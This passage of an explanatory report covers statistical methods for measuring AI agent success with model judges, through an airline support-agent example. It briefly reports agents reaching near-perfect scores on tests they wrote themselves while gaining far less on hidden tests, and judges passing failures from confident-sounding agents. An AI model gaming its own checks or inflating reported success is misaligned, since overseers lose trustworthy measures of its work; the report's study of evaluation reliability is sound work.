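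Another common remedy is a panel, in which several judges score the same episode and the majority decides. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, at least two of them miss the same failure only 10% of the time:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Now suppose that half of each judge's misses come from one misleading kind of episode, 10% of all failures, that fools all three. The majority then misses 13%, and adding more judges can never bring the figure below 10%. The same holds for averaged scores. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of

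σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. A panel can therefore reduce random variation, such as verdicts that change with presentation order, but it can't correct a misreading of the fare rules that every judge shares.

The labelled sample is a better test of how much error judges share than the correlations between their scores. Those correlations were 0.83 to 0.86 for the three judges in An and colleagues' validation, but accurate judges would also agree closely, because some trajectories are better than others. In the labelled sample, two judges that each miss 10 of 50 true failures would have about 2 misses in common if their errors were independent. If they have 8 in common, the second judge adds little, and the airline would do better to spend the money on a different kind of evidence, such as a state check.

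Requiring all three judges to pass an episode reduces false passes further, but if each judge independently passes 90% of true successes, the panel will pass only 73% of them.

### When no outcome can be checked

All these tests assume that someone can find out the right verdict, but for some work nobody can, at least not in time to be useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such case, the choice between proposals for AI safety research. (It is unrelated to *A Matter of TASTE*.) A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

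The first difficulty was that the researchers often disagreed with each other. Before any discussion, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. For each set of proposals, four researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. Among revised preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

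The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, plus or minus about 10 points. Almost all the models tested were statistically close to chance. Models that led on general tests of agents, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than the rest. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. They think future models could close the gap with people.

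The comparison may understate what both the researchers and the model can do. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The 77% also describes unusually clear cases, because the selection removed pairs with close scores. Where reviews already exist, they can supply larger sets of labels. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reviewers' assessments to label the 1,099 real research proposals in SoundnessBench. They also had experts judge 327 of the proposals from the proposal alone.

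More labels would narrow the margin of error, but they would still only record preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals in Baig and colleagues' study to see which led to better research, so a judge that matched the experts on every pair would only have learned to predict their opinions. The airline also has a few questions that are matters of opinion, such as whether the agent was sympathetic enough to a passenger who had missed a funeral. If two members of staff agree on the answer only slightly more often than they would by chance, their labels can't show whether the judge is right, and a score for sympathy shouldn't count towards the success rate.

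## Computing a success rate and its margin of error

The airline's judge passed 240 of 400 episodes, a success rate of 60%. To correct this figure for the judge's mistakes, the developers run a new audit, separate from the sample they used to test the judge. They generate 100 more tasks in the same way as the first 100 and run the agent once on each. People label these episodes by the same procedure as before, and the judge scores them too.

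| | People pass it | People fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 54 | 10 |
| Judge fails it | 6 | 30 |

People pass 60 of the 100 episodes and the judge passes 64. The judge's sensitivity is 54 / 60 = 0.90 and its specificity is 30 / 40 = 0.75. The airline can combine the fallible judge's many verdicts with the few labels from people in several ways.

### Correcting the judge's count

The judge's pass rate combines its true passes and its false passes. Let θ be the true success rate, p the share of episodes the judge passes, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Then

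p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model judges. For the airline it gives

(0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54

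To check this, suppose 54% of the 400 episodes (about 215) truly succeeded. The judge would pass 90% of those, or 194, and 25% of the 185 failures, or 46. That makes 240, as observed.

The formula becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If the judge is guessing, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the denominator is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimator grows with 1 / (Se + Sp − 1)², and that epidemiologists have long warned against using the estimator indiscriminately. The airline's denominator of 0.65 magnifies errors about 1.5 times, while a denominator of 0.2 would magnify them five times.

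A small audit can produce an impossible corrected rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to judgments about whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the audit as in the main test. The audit may contain easier tasks, as long as the judge still misses the same share of failures and passes the same share of successes. This helps when the audit and the main test differ, but the assumption is strong because a judge's accuracy often varies with the type of task.

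### Why 400 episodes count as 160

A standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the true value. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate should contain the true value 95% of the time. If the 400 episodes were independent, the standard error of the judge's pass rate would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.024.

The four attempts at a task are not independent, because they tend to succeed or fail together. The intra-task correlation, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way, and 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks.

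The design effect converts this correlation into lost information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For B attempts per task,

design effect = 1 + (B − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.5 for the airline, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the 400 episodes provide as much information as 400 / 2.5 = 160 independent ones. The standard error rises to √(0.24 / 160) = 0.039. Developers can get the same result without estimating ρ by averaging the four verdicts on each task and computing the standard error from the 100 averages.

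A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation on seven collections of agent trajectories, including these four.

| Collection | Episodes | Tasks | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service conversations (τ²-Bench) | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 257 |
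| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 17.6 | 30 |
| Websites, labelled by experts | 200 | 68 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 91 |
| Simple web tasks, weak agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 39 |

The service conversations have the lowest correlation of the four but still lose four fifths of their information, because each task has about 15 attempts. (These collections pool attempts by different agents, so the correlation for a single agent may differ.)

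Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the variance into two parts. For M tasks with N attempts each,

variance = (variance between tasks) / M + (variance within tasks) / (M × N)

For the airline this is 0.12 / 100 + 0.12 / 400 = 0.0015, and the square root is again 0.039. More attempts per task shrink only the second term. Doubling the attempts to eight per task would lower the standard error to 0.037, while spending the same money on 100 more tasks would lower it to 0.027. In Milletarì and Kundu's artificial example of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, when the correct figure was 0.073. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, cites work by Evan Miller in which the correct standard errors were more than three times those from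 the usual calculation.

If the airline only wants to know how the agent does on these 100 tasks, it leaves out the first part of the variance, and the standard error is √0.0003 = 0.017. To estimate how the agent will do on new requests, it needs both parts.

An agent's success rate can vary between runs even on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. An improvement of two or three points between single runs may therefore be due to chance alone.

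Asking the judge the same question repeatedly adds even less information than repeating a task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times on a benchmark called VerifyBench. The ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings would.

### Four margins of error

The simplest estimate ignores the judge. Human reviewers passed 60 of 100 audited episodes, so the estimated success rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049. A method that uses the judge is worth using only if it gives a more precise estimate.

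The Rogan–Gladen estimate depends on three uncertain numbers, and its variance combines theirs:

[Var(p) + θ² × Var(Se) + (1 − θ)² × Var(Sp)] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The pass rate has a variance of 0.24 / 160 = 0.0015. The sensitivity is estimated from 60 successes, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 60 = 0.0015. The specificity is estimated from only 40 failures, and its variance is larger, at 0.75 × 0.25 / 40 = 0.0047. With θ at 0.54, the numerator is 0.0029, and dividing by 0.65² gives 0.0069. The standard error is therefore 0.083, far larger than it would be if we ignored the judge.

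Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that corrects the judge's average error directly. It starts with the judge's pass rate on the 400 episodes and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated success in the audit:

0.60 − (0.64 − 0.60) = 0.56

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the estimate's variance as the sum of noise from the judged sample and noise from the labelled sample. The judged sample contributes 0.0015. In the audit, the judge's verdict minus the human label is +1 for the ten false passes, −1 for the six false fails and 0 otherwise. These differences have a variance of 0.16 − 0.04² = 0.158, so the labelled sample contributes 0.158 / 100 = 0.0016. The total variance is 0.0031, which gives a standard error of 0.056, still larger than the standard error from the human labels alone.

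*PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned version that decides how much weight to give the judge. It starts from the human labels and adjusts them by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two pass rates:

θ = 0.60 + λ × (0.60 − 0.64)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. The best value depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels. Their covariance in the audit is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.156, and the variance of the verdicts is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230, so

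λ = (0.156 / 100) / (0.0015 + 0.230 / 100) = 0.41

The estimate is 0.60 − 0.41 × 0.04 = 0.584. Its variance is the variance of the human audit minus the reduction from using the judge, 0.0024 − 0.41 × 0.00156 = 0.00176, which gives a standard error of 0.042.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 60% | 0.039 | 52% to 68% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 54% | 0.083 | 38% to 70% |
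| Human audit alone | 60% | 0.049 | 50% to 70% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 56% | 0.056 | 45% to 67% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 58% | 0.042 | 50% to 67% |

The uncorrected judge has the smallest standard error, but that figure doesn't include the judge's bias, which running more episodes would not remove. The other four estimates differ by less than their margins of error, so they don't conflict.

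A mediocre judge adds little to good labels. Using 136 human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.042, so the judge's 400 verdicts reduced the error as much as 36 more human labels would have. A perfect judge's verdicts would have been worth 160 labels.

The order of the three corrections in this example holds more generally. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples the plain method is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no method of this type beats the tuned one. The paper also tests the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The average width of the 90% interval ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which covers almost every possible value, from 0.35 to 0.44 with the plain method, and from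 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned one.

Even the tuned result is less impressive than it looks. Each test had 41 to 49 human labels, and the usual formula applied to those labels alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity summing to 1.14 to 1.46, and apparently added nothing.

The ranking assumes that the audit and the main test use the same kinds of tasks, as the airline's do. If the audit used last year's easier tasks, prediction-powered inference would mix two different success rates. Rogan–Gladen could still work if the judge's error rates had stayed the same.

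The airline's 0.042 is also slightly too small. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that choosing λ from the same labels used in the estimate understates the variance. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against the usual normal-distribution intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, is a common alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives steps for using the Rogan–Gladen estimator that also apply to the airline.

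1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all four verdicts on each.
2. Draw a new sensitivity and specificity at random, based on the 60 successes and 40 failures in the audit.
3. Apply the formula and record the result.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

If the judge made no mistakes of one kind in the audit, step 2 would treat it as incapable of making them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing the rates from a distribution that allows for mistakes that didn't appear in the audit.

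None of these corrections removes the simulation gap. They estimate how often people would judge the agent successful with simulated passengers.

### The most a judge can save

More judged episodes would improve the airline's estimate, but only up to a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a bound for any unbiased method that combines a random sample of true labels with pass-or-fail verdicts from a judge. If r is the correlation between verdicts and labels, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

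1 / (1 − r²)

For the airline, r² = 0.156² / (0.24 × 0.230) = 0.44, so the limit is 1.79. Even with a million judged conversations, the estimate from 100 labels would be at most as precise as one from 179 labels alone.

The paper's subtitle states a simpler rule, that a model judge "won't beat twice the data". This rule also assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds. Then r² is at most 0.5 and the multiplier at most 2. Dorner and colleagues have in mind new models that are better at the task than the judge is at judging it. The airline's judge agrees with people on 84% of episodes and the agent succeeds on about 60%, so only the general limit applies.

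Suppose the agent improves until it succeeds 90% of the time, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge's verdicts now match people's on 88.5% of episodes, so the condition holds. But the judge's limit falls from 1.79 to 1.38, because more than half of the episodes it marks as failures are now successes. These wrongly marked successes make up 9% of all episodes, while correctly marked failures make up 7.5%. A judge can therefore become less useful as the agent gets better, even though the judge's verdicts match people's more often.

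In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when strong models judged a much weaker one. They point out two ways around their rule. Developers can choose which episodes to label instead of sampling at random, although this seldom helped much in their tests, or they can make judging much easier than doing the task. The APEX-Agents judge received narrow criteria that often contained the right figure, and its correlation was high enough for a multiplier of about 14, though that number is for verdicts on single criteria, not whole episodes. Improving the judge this way should help the airline much more than collecting more verdicts from the one it has.

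### When unequal leniency reverses a ranking

A judge that is equally lenient towards two agents ranks them correctly, but unequal leniency can reverse the ranking, even when the judge is not grading itself as in the earlier example. Suppose the airline's old agent truly succeeds 55% of the time and the new one 50%. The judge recognizes 90% of both agents' successes. It recognizes 80% of the old agent's failures but only 60% of the new one's, perhaps because the new agent writes more confident messages.

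| | True rate | True passes | False passes | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 55% | 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 | 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.090 | 58.5% |
| New agent | 50% | 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.450 | 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.200 | 65.0% |

The new agent is 5 points worse but appears 6.5 points better. Running more episodes would only make the developers more confident in the wrong answer. The web-agent judge in AgentRewardBench made this kind of mistake when it ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

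Correcting each agent's measured rate with its own specificity recovers the true rates: (0.585 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 55% and (0.65 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 50%. Correcting both with the average specificity of 0.7 gives 47.5% and 58.3%, which still ranks the agents in the wrong order. The airline therefore needs human labels for both agents.

High overall agreement doesn't protect against this. Dorner and colleagues show that when a judge has agreement rate a, the success rate it reports can be off by as much as 1 − a in either direction. With agreement of 84%, two agents' scores could in the worst case be wrong by 16 points in opposite directions, so only a true difference of more than 32 points would guarantee that they are ranked correctly.

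Separate corrections also widen the margin of error. With 100 human labels per agent, the standard error is about 0.05 for each rate and about 0.07 for the difference, so a true difference of 5 points could not be reliably distinguished from noise. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* corrected the two sides of a comparison separately, the interval included zero, so the paper did not use the result as a headline.

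Running both agents on the same tasks gives a smaller margin of error for the difference between them, because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training, with 20 attempts at each task, scored by a state check. On 104 booking tasks, the success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, each with a standard error of more than 3 points, but the standard error for the difference was only 1.1 points. This is almost exactly what run-to-run noise alone would produce, so the improvement is well established for those 104 tasks. A claim about new booking tasks needs a wider margin, since the trained model did worse than before on 24 of the 104.

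### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate of 60% can describe an agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, or one that solves every task six times in ten. Two measures distinguish these agents: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench.

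pass@k suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as code with a test suite. pass^k is better for an airline, where a passenger whose booking the agent ruins gets no benefit from the three other attempts.

For a task with c successes in n attempts, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Developers calculate the estimate for each task and then average over tasks. If the airline's agent succeeds in three of four attempts, there are six possible pairs of attempts. All six contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. Three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.5.

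Squaring the success rate instead (0.75² = 0.56) gives an estimate that is too high on average, because it counts the same lucky attempt twice. The bias almost disappears with 15 successes in 20 attempts, the number of attempts *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses for every task: the estimate is 0.55, compared with 0.56 from squaring.

The measures can differ widely for the same agent. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because of intra-task correlation, as the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

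The two measures can also rank agents differently. *Bank-World* (2026) tested three models on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each.

| Model family | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Solved in all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 0% |
| Opus | 68% | 24% |

The Opus model solved the fewest tasks at least once but was by far the most dependable. With only 25 tasks, the differences in the middle column are just one to three tasks and mean little, but the gap in the last column is more convincing. *Bank-World* adds that pass^k predicts future reliability only if attempts at a task are independent and the agent's set-up doesn't change.

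Reporting both measures can show what kind of improvement an agent has made. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, training raised the single-attempt success rate and estimates of repeated success, but the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and was almost zero at pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

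Judge errors distort both measures more than they distort a single success rate. If the airline's judge makes its mistakes independently on each attempt, it will pass at least one of four failed attempts at a task 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). When all four attempts succeed, it will pass them all only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Correcting the overall success rate doesn't remove this distortion, so repeated-attempt measures are safest with a state check.

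### Deciding which verdicts need no human check

The methods so far estimate a rate for the whole set of episodes. A developer may also want to know which individual verdicts are safe to accept without a person reading the conversation. Gan and colleagues studied this with a judge that scores each episode from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a success. Episodes below a threshold automatically count as failures, and people read the rest. They aim to set the threshold as high as possible while being 95% confident that true successes make up no more than a chosen share of the automatic failures, such as 10%.

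The usual method for guaranteeing that the error stays within a budget treats every labelled episode as independent. On the simple web tasks, where the intra-task correlation was 0.80, this method gave a threshold that covered 98% of episodes with an error budget of 20%. Gan and colleagues then repeatedly resampled the tasks to see how much the error would vary with a different set. The error exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the resamples, compared with the 5% that the guarantee allows.

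The 98% is less remarkable because only 16% of those episodes were successes. A rule that rejected every episode without reading it would have had an error rate of 16%, already within the budget. The evidence against the ordinary method is also limited, since the method exceeded its guaranteed rate only on this collection. It stayed within that rate in Gan and colleagues' simulations, including three designed to break it.

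Their alternative, TaskBoot, is a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks.

1. Fix 40 possible thresholds in advance, spread across the range of the judge's scores.
2. For each threshold, count how many of each task's episodes fall below it and how many of those are true successes.
3. Draw as many tasks as there are in the labelled set, allowing repeats and keeping all of a task's episodes together. Calculate the error rate among the episodes below the threshold.
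4. Repeat step 3 many times (800 in the simulations) and find the value that all but 0.125% of the error rates stay below. The usual 5% is divided by 40 because there are 40 chances to be lucky.
5. Accept the threshold if that value is within the budget, and use the accepted threshold that covers the most episodes.
6. Check the error rate once on tasks that played no part in choosing the threshold.

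TaskBoot's guarantee is approximate, with no mathematical proof that it holds for small samples. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the guarantee failed in at most 1% of trials. Stricter methods have such a proof, but they certified nothing on any of the seven collections, so they were not a practical alternative.

With a budget of 10%, a small judge trained on labelled trajectories could take over 29.7% of the service conversations and 58.5% of the expert-labelled web episodes, with error rates on fresh tasks of about 1% and 3%. At six minutes per episode, that would save roughly 30 hours of reading per thousand service conversations and 59 hours per thousand web episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol could take over more of the web episodes, 70.4%, but none of the service conversations. Rescaling its scores wouldn't help, because the method uses only their order, and rescaling doesn't change the order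 when a judge ranks some successes among the clearest failures.

Almost all the conversations the airline could skip reading are ones that clearly went wrong. No judge could certify any successes with a 10% budget, so people would still have to read the conversations that seem to have gone well, which is where false passes occur.

Gan and colleagues also used the method to choose training data for the judge. The judge labels new episodes, and its next round of training uses only those in the certified region, all of which are labeled as failures. Across six rounds of collection, between 0% and 4.1% of these labels were wrong. On the service conversations, two rounds raised the certified share from 29.3% to 34.7% without any new human labels for training.

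On the web episodes, a second round lowered the certified share from 58.5% to 46.5%, although only 2.4% of its labels were wrong. Gan and colleagues attribute the fall to the one-sided selection, in which the judge kept learning from failures it already recognized easily. The error budget limits the number of wrong labels but doesn't make the labelled episodes representative.

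## Letting an agent design the whole evaluation

So far, the airline's developers have made most of the decisions, including which situations to test, how to score them and when a judge is good enough. They could instead give a coding agent the support agent's source code and ask for a complete evaluation. The coding agent would choose the tasks, write the checkers, run pilots and repair whatever failed. For this to work, the code it writes has to run on real episodes, and the scores have to separate good agents from bad ones.

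### From source code to a scoring program

Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, mainly studied whether the code works. Their system, EvalAgent, is the coding assistant Claude Code with written procedures for each of six evaluation stages, reusable code and templates, and a tool that looks up current documentation for software libraries.

1. It reads the agent's source code and some recorded trajectories, then writes a plan with a few criteria and a way to score each one.
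2. It writes test scenarios, each with a request and the expected behaviour.
3. It adds a few lines to the agent's code so that the agent records its steps.
4. It runs the agent on the scenarios and collects the trajectories.
5. It writes the scoring code, which can combine programmed checks with a judge.
6. It reports the results, the likely causes of failures and suggested fixes.

They tested it on AgentEvalBench, a collection of 20 agents that includes one that searches for hotels and one that operates network switches. Each agent came with a generic request to evaluate it and a specific one, such as checking how well hotel results match the requested dates and location. Every system worked from the same recorded trajectories, so the experiment tests the plan and the scoring code but not the test scenarios.

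The main measure, Eval@1, is the share of the 40 cases in which the generated code runs and gives meaningful results the first time. Code that gives every trajectory a zero, or that scores invented data, counts as a failure. The following results used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model.

| Set-up | Eval@1 |
|---|---|
| Single prompt, no tools | 17.5% |
| Coding assistant with source code only | 60% |
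| Coding assistant with source code and trajectories | 35% |
| The same, writing a plan first | 30% |
| EvalAgent | 65% |
| EvalAgent without documentation lookup | 20% |

The fairest comparison is with the assistant that wrote a plan first, because the main difference is that it lacked EvalAgent's instructions. The instructions raised the success rate from 30% to 65%, but with this model the gain depended entirely on looking up current documentation. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, removing the lookup lowered the rate only from 62.5% to 47.5%. Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures came from one mistake in how its code used a scoring library, and fixing it would raise the rate to an estimated 87.5%. The assistant that saw only source code had a success rate close to EvalAgent's, but some of its evaluations ran on stand-in data instead of the agent's real behaviour.

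The instructions also changed what the code measured. Without them, the assistant often wrote a sensible plan but didn't follow it. One plan called for experts to rate answers from 1 to 5, but the code only looked for keywords. For a trip planner, the code counted words that matched a list of 30 action verbs, so a sentence about a closed museum could score as well as a detailed itinerary. The plan-first assistant used keyword matching in 15 of its 20 evaluations, and EvalAgent used it in 4. The plan-first assistant's evaluations averaged 1,902 lines of code and 12 metrics, compared with 289 lines and 1.4 metrics for EvalAgent's.

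Three experts compared the two systems' work without knowing which system had produced it. They preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of comparisons and the other system's in 10%. The criteria favoured concise code, which EvalAgent had been instructed to write, so the comparison was somewhat tilted towards it. A larger limitation is that the experts assessed the design of each evaluation, not its verdicts. A generated judge could have relevant criteria and tidy code and still pass most failures, as several judges in earlier sections did.

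### Tests that are too easy

An evaluation that runs can also be too easy to be useful. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build complete agents for business tasks and write their own tests. In 86 of 132 builds, the new agent reached a near-perfect score on the builder's tests, and in 26 it did so on the first attempt. The test sets were small, with a median of 7.5 cases. When Claude Opus 4.8 revised airline agents, scores rose by an average of 37 points on its own tests and by 6 on hidden tests.

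Human direction seems to help when a model designs a benchmark. Li, Jin and colleagues had a model design benchmarks for research agents with varying amounts of human help. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the benchmark the model designed alone. On a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 when the designing model had a one-sentence brief from a person, and 65.9 when it had a detailed specification and selected source material.

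Human advice during the work also mattered. Another benchmark was still too easy after five rounds of revision, so the researchers continued revising it both with and without advice on how to build the tasks, such as using complete files instead of excerpts. The designing model scored 64.2 on the version made with advice and 88.1 on the version made without it. That model also reviewed the benchmarks' quality, so some of the lower scores may come from faulty tasks. The unaided result comes from a single run on a subject the model chose, so its difficulty isn't directly comparable with that of the others.

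*AutoSciBench* (2026) reports more success with automatically generated benchmarks. In computational biology, agents' average accuracy was 22.4 percentage points lower on them than on benchmarks curated by people, and in materials science it was 25.5 points lower. The generated tasks also received higher quality ratings. The system may have needed less help than the model in Li, Jin and colleagues' study because it started from existing benchmarks, so people had already made many of the decisions about what was worth testing.

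The best agent for a job may not be the best at designing a test for it. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write and answer exam questions, and found only a moderate correlation (0.37) between the two skills. Models that wrote more broken questions also tended to write tests that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). Both figures are based on about six models, so they are suggestive at best.

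### Nine designers, three hours each

In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could design a cheap evaluation that gives the same results as established, expensive ones. Nine agents designed evaluations of 13 candidate models, and Zhang and colleagues compared the results with the models' published scores on 14 target benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, involve long tasks with tools, which makes them expensive to repeat for every new version of a model.

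Each designer had three hours, $100 for its own thinking and $100 for trying out questions on models. It had to produce at least 100 questions, with grading code and fixed weights. The evaluation had to give each candidate one score for coding, one for office work and one for reasoning. The designer could write new questions or select and adapt existing ones. While designing the evaluation, it could call only four of the candidates and see scores from only six of the target benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues then froze the evaluation and ran it on all 13 candidates, with a spending limit of $120.

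They compared the results with each target benchmark in two ways. The first is the concordance correlation coefficient, which measures whether two sets of scores match in both level and order. If x is a candidate's score on the new evaluation and y its score on the target benchmark,

concordance = 100 × 2 × Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

The first measure is 100 when the new evaluation's scores are identical to the target's, and it can be negative when the new evaluation reverses the order. The second, pairwise agreement, is the share of candidate pairs that the new evaluation puts in the same order as the target. A tie on the new evaluation counts as half an agreement.

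Suppose three models score 80%, 60% and 40% on a target benchmark, and two designers produce the following evaluations.

| | Target benchmark | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Model C | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Concordance | | 37 | 50 |
| Pairwise agreement | | 100% | 67% |

The first design ranks all three pairs of models correctly, but its scores are 30 points too low. The second gets the average score right but ranks models B and C in the wrong order. A developer choosing between models would want the first, while one who needs to know the success rate might prefer the second, although its scores for B and C are each wrong by 20 points.

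### How well the designs matched the benchmarks

Eight of the nine designers produced an evaluation that ran to the end. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built a simpler test by drawing 120 questions at random from 16 public sources. People chose the sources, the number of questions from each and the graders, but nobody ran pilots or revised anything.

| Designer | Concordance, visible targets | Concordance, hidden targets | Concordance, all targets | Pairwise agreement, all targets |
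|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.0 | 24.2 | 22.8 | 69.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.8 | 26.1 | 22.6 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.9 | 24.7 | 21.8 | 64.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 18.0 | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 63.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.3 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.8 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 63.5% |
| Random sample of public questions | 9.3 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 68.3% |

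The best designs put about 75% of pairs in the right order. An evaluation that gave every model the same score would get 50%, and no evaluation could exceed 91%, because different target benchmarks put some pairs in different orders. The best designs therefore got about 60% of the way from 50% to 91%.

The concordance figures look worse, partly because the target benchmarks have incompatible scores. Six candidates averaged 87.6% on one coding benchmark and 0.75% on another, and a single coding score can't match both. When Zhang and colleagues kept only eight targets with more compatible scores, Fable 5.1's design rose to 33.5 and took first place from Astra's.

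Results on the visible targets were a poor guide to which design would do best on the hidden ones. Fable 5.1's design had the highest concordance on the visible targets but came fourth on the hidden ones, where Grok's came first. On pairwise agreement, Grok's led on the visible targets and Kimi K3's on the hidden ones. Seven of the eight designs had higher pairwise agreement on the hidden targets than on the visible ones, though the hidden targets may have been easier to match.

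The random sample was a strong baseline. On the 12 candidates that completed it, seven of the eight agents' designs had higher concordance, but only four had higher pairwise agreement, two of them by less than a point. In coding, the random sample put 75% of pairs in the right order, more than any agent's design did. People did much of the work in this baseline, since someone had to know which sources and graders were worth using. A developer with that knowledge may gain little from three hours of an agent's research.

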